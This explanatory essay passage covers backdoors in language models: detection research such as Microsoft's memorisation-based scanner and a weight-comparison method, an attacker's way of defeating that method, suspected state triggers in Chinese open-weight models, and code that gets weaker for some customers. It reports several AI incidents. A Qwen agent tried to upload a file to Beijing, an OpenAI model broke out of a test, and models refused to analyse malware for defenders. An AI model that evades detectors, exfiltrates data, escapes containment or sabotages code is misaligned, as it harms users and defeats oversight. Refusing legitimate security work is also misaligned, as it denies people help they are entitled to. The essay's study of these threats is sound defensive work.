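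Kaneko expects examples to come from deliberate attempts to break the model and from investigations after an attack. In one experiment they came from Piccolo, an existing tool that searches for strings that make a model misbehave. This worked well for triggers made of one or two strings and needed more examples for three to eight, but it mostly failed for ten. Piccolo was also given the malicious reply to look for, which a real auditor might not know. Even an auditor who knows the reply may not be able to find the trigger. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues could work back from a known bad behaviour to its trigger in toy backdoors, but not in more realistic settings.

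Recognising a trigger can also be easier than making one, as with digital signatures, and Kaneko's theorem guarantees only that the defender can recognise triggers. If some training procedure could learn a signature check from examples, poisoning might in principle install a rule that everyone can check but only the attacker can satisfy. Nothing suggests that ordinary training can do this, and for phrases and writing styles the difference between recognising a trigger and making one hardly matters.

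The largest gap is in who the attacker is. Kaneko lists six ways for information about a trigger rule to enter a model:

- the labels of poisoned examples
- training inputs optimised to fit the rule
- the randomness used in training
- direct changes to the weights
- a secret supplied with the input when the model runs
- an outside service that the model consults

The theorem rules out cryptographic protection only for the labels and the secret supplied with the input. Someone who slips documents into a public dataset controls little beyond the labels. The theorem doesn't apply to a model's maker, who can edit the model's weights or choose its random numbers, as the known key-protected backdoors require.

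### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for an auditor who has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. When it gives a poisoned model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, the model often outputs those examples, including the trigger.

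The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way and picks out strings that recur. It then tests fragments of those strings for three signs:

- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others.
- The model's output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor narrows the range of possible replies.
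- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the fragment.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and on 13 clean ones. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply to the trigger, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. In the five failures, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the recited text or didn't rank it among the top ten candidates. The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner missed one of them. In another, it found a string that worked but looked nothing like the planted trigger.

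These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The final check also used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so an auditor has to guess what kind of misbehaviour to measure.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss some kinds of trigger and should be used alongside other defences. It offers no formal guarantee and can't examine a model available only through a company's servers. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they tested mainly fixed phrases, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to its trigger.

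It also depends on memorisation, which isn't always strong. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test models responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter stood out most, although the team had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method offers little help in finding an arbitrary password, because there are no related topics that could lead to it.

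Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean variants, without running the suspect model. It looks for tokens to which the suspect model has become unusually sensitive. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, its top candidate was a piece of the trigger phrase. The models were small, with around 360 million parameters. Khilar calls the result an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but it goes further, because it doesn't require the defender to have examples of the trigger, as Kaneko's claim does.

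Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, by penalising the telltale sign during training. That attacker has to control the training objective as well as some of the data, so the method is better suited to catching an outsider who contaminated a dataset than a developer who planted the trigger.

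## Open-weight models and the suspicion of state-planted triggers

In public debate, the suspect is usually the developer, especially a Chinese developer acting for its government. The worry centres on open-weight models, which many companies adopted partly for safety. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, an October 2026 blog post from the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes these companies' reasoning that if they run the weights on their own servers, their data can't leave the building. Dual EC is a good reason to doubt this, because its users also ran it on their own machines and anyone could read the whole algorithm.

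Open weights do offer some protection. A company that keeps its model on its own servers sees every prompt and can change the model at any time, so a government with power over that company doesn't need a hidden trigger. The maker of an open-weight model has no such access to the copies other people run, so if it wants to control them later, it has to build that control into the weights before release.

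### How far one developer's weights spread

Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing open models, said in its spring report that Chinese models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads. American models made up 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Many developers also fine-tune the models they download, which means training them further for their own purposes. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the models these developers start from, reports that 70% of newly fine-tuned models have a Chinese base.

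Alibaba's Qwen family is the largest. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from it. Some American products use Chinese models. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, lists Airbnb's customer service and an in-house model at Thomson Reuters as built on Qwen, and the model in the coding tool Cursor as built on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. People who use these products may never learn whose weights they depend on, just as few users of products containing RSA's library had heard of Dual EC.

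Download counts are only a rough guide to use. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), but the models that have caused alarm are far larger. Many copies also don't come directly from the developer. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* counted over 180,000 models on Hugging Face compressed to run on smaller machines. Many of these are redistributed by third parties, any of whom could tamper with a copy, as the intruder at Juniper did with Dual EC.

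### Who worries and who doubts

China's government openly shapes these models. Origin notes in a research post that rules from 2023 require generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and that regulators test models before release. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Qwen as having no memory of Tiananmen Square, and DeepSeek's R1 model censors its answers even when users run it offline. But open censorship is very different from a secret trigger, and Origin looked for public evidence that any state gives its labs a ready-made backdoor and found none.

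American officials have acted on the suspicion anyway. 林 (2026) reports in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器* that the Department of Homeland Security asked civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek's models from their purchasing. Luria reports that House committees are investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models. Officials also have concerns other than sabotage. Luong mainly discusses how open models strengthen Chinese industry.

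Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argues that limits on American developers wouldn't stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He was discussing dangerous capabilities rather than hidden triggers, but a ban on open weights would concentrate power in the same way whatever its purpose.

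The precedent is American: the NSA supplied Dual EC, and the Snowden documents describe a large budget for influencing commercial products. A user in Brazil or India who asks whether the Chinese government has planted a trigger in Qwen has at least as much historical reason to ask whether the US government has planted one in Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Nobody has produced public evidence of a state-planted trigger in those models either. China's power over its developers is easier to document because the rules are public, but Dual EC is still the best-documented case of a state covertly weakening a standard.

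### Code that gets weaker for some customers

In each suspicious case, the developer may have planted a trigger, training for another purpose may have produced the behaviour as a side effect, or the model may have made an ordinary error.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. According to Luria, the model wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% when it didn't. When the testers asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins.

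This would be inefficient sabotage. Mentioning Tibet added about one vulnerable program for every 12 requests, from a model that already wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Anybody who found the flaws could use them, including China's rivals, and a missing login is easy to notice. Ordinary error can explain the 19% baseline but not a rise tied to one topic. The rise is most likely a side effect, since teaching a model to avoid or disparage a subject could also affect the code it writes when that subject comes up.

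The consultancy Booz Allen then reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the code was for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder showed the largest increase, 130%.

Luria's own study, published in October 2026 by the AI security company Hirundo, tested Qwen3-Coder more strictly. Hirundo asked the model thousands of times to build the same small web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase identifying the customer changed. The model built 190 apps for "a US defense contractor", 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, so it counted only exploitable flaws.

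The American contractor's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable than the Chinese contractor's. The Hong Kong group's apps were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, the American contractor's apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though this comparison used only 70 apps per prompt.

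The 19% is a relative increase, so its strength as evidence depends on how many apps were hackable in the first place. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, the counts would be 95 and 113, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If 70% were hackable, the counts would be 133 and 158, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time.

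Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result. It markets a treatment called Westernization, which removes a model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party from its weights, and it reports that all three gaps disappeared in a treated copy of Qwen3-Coder. The benchmark and both versions of the model are public, so other teams can check this.

Luria presents the result as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. That is reasonable, because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer. But the result doesn't show why the behaviour is there. If anything, the treatment suggests a side effect of the model's political alignment, because Hirundo targeted that alignment and the gaps disappeared too. A trigger planted separately for sabotage might have survived, although further changes to the weights could also have disrupted it by accident. Luria calls the earlier findings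 "early evidence of backdoors" but also writes that the customer ends up with the same weak app "whatever the cause". The harm is indeed the same, but an accusation of sabotage requires evidence of the cause.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

Five days after Hirundo's study, Cohere reported an incident involving a different Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), Cohere was testing the model as an agent that could run commands on a computer, and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use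 no tools.

Nothing left the test machine, which had no outside connection. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere estimates in Constantin that, even at that rate, a service with 10 million weekly agent turns might produce as many as 100 of these calls a week.

Cohere said that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. It also has a commercial interest, since in May it released its own open-weight model as a secure alternative to Chinese ones, according to Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*. But it published the raw record of the incident and a script for reproducing its tests.

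Alibaba did not respond publicly in the days that followed. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that the company was not immediately available, and Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that it had not answered questions from VentureBeat and The Register. By then people had downloaded the model more than three million times.

A planted upload would probably have a fixed destination, so the security company Check Point looked for one. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), its researchers gave the model the recorded command up to the point where the destination should appear and let it finish the command 64 times. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). Just swapping the order of two download tools in an earlier command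 changed how often the model then used one of them to contact the network.

These replays start after the model has begun the upload, so they can't show why it began or how often it would do so in a fresh task. They do make a predetermined collection point unlikely. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) gives another reason to doubt there was one, reporting that the storage address did not exist and that someone else could have claimed it. A spy would be unlikely to send stolen data to an address that any stranger could register. Dual EC's backdoor, by contrast, was useful only to whoever held the key.

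The failed repetition also counts against a planted trigger, because a trigger in the prompt should usually have set off the upload again when the same prompt was repeated. An ordinary error could explain part of the record, since the model's reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange that never took place. But a random error doesn't explain why the model produced a working sequence of commands for exploring a machine and sending out a file.

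Training could explain the upload attempt that Cohere reported. AI Productivity describes a separate case in which a firewall at Alibaba Cloud detected an agent probing internal networks and connecting to outside addresses during training. The team training the agent concluded that this behavior was a side effect of rewarding it for completing tasks with tools. Qwen may have learned similar habits, and a model trained by Alibaba would plausibly have seen many Alibaba addresses. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers consulted by TechCrunch also thought a training quirk was more likely than espionage.

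An American case helps test the espionage theory. Hall recounts that in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face. That went much further than Qwen's blocked upload, yet it would be weak evidence that the US government had planted a trigger. Wes concludes that the evidence on Qwen supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor", and that companies should still withhold broad permissions from the model until someone has investigated.

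### What could show intent

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a state-planted trigger in any released model. That is weak evidence that none exists, because an unused trigger may leave nothing to find, and existing scanners would miss many kinds of trigger.

Finding a trigger would not settle whether a model had been backdoored either. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that ordinary models have many behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which nobody objects to. Whether a behaviour is a backdoor depends on its purpose, which the weights don't record.

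A long random string that reliably made a model write exploitable code would be hard to explain innocently, as would a digital signature check inside the weights. Either would show that somebody had planted something, but not who. It could have been the developer, an employee, an outsider who poisoned the training data, or whoever repackaged the copy being examined. Comparing that copy with the developer's original release could rule out only the repackager.

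To implicate a state, investigators would need the kinds of evidence that exposed the NSA's role in Dual EC, such as emails, contracts, payments and leaked documents. Training records would also help if they showed who had added the examples containing the trigger. Hall notes that open-weight developers don't usually release their training data or code. Even if they did, according to the LessWrong essay, a competent attacker would have hidden any traces in the data.

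A Chinese developer also has a better excuse than the NSA had. The NSA never explained why NIST's certification rule required the NSA's own points. A developer whose model writes worse code for Tibetans can reply that the law requires political training and that the training had an unintended effect. On the present evidence, this is probably true, but a developer could give the same explanation to hide a real trigger on the same topics.

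### Replacing a model

NIST could drop Dual EC on suspicion because it had replacements ready. Replacing a model takes more work, depending on what a company has built on it. A company whose software only sends prompts to the model can switch to another, adjust the prompts and retest everything. A company that has fine-tuned the model has to repeat that training on a new base, because changes to one model's weights don't generally carry over to another's.

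A developer also cannot recall a model. Alibaba could publish corrected weights, but the old ones would remain on other people's machines and in the derived models, which Le Recul puts at more than 113,000. Each owner would have to learn of the problem and decide to act.

Editing the existing weights, as Hirundo did, is cheaper than training a new model from scratch. On ten other coding tasks, the treated model built working apps as often as the original. But Hirundo knew which gaps to measure, and nobody can run the same check for a trigger that hasn't been found.

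Companies can also limit the damage without settling what caused it. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the use of isolated environments. An agent that can reach only approved addresses can't upload files to Beijing, whether by design or by accident. Shumow and Ferguson's proposed fix for Dual EC likewise didn't depend on knowing whether the weakness was deliberate. Restricting an agent doesn't help with insecure code, however, because the weakness ships with the finished program. Companies have to review and attack-test that code, as they need to do with any model that gets one program in five wrong.

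A ban would also have drawbacks. When Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI model's intrusion, the American commercial models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, noted that this happened just as the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. Officials who want to exclude Chinese models would also have to decide whether to exclude products derived from them, since a rule that names DeepSeek leaves unclear whether it covers an American product built on DeepSeek's weights.
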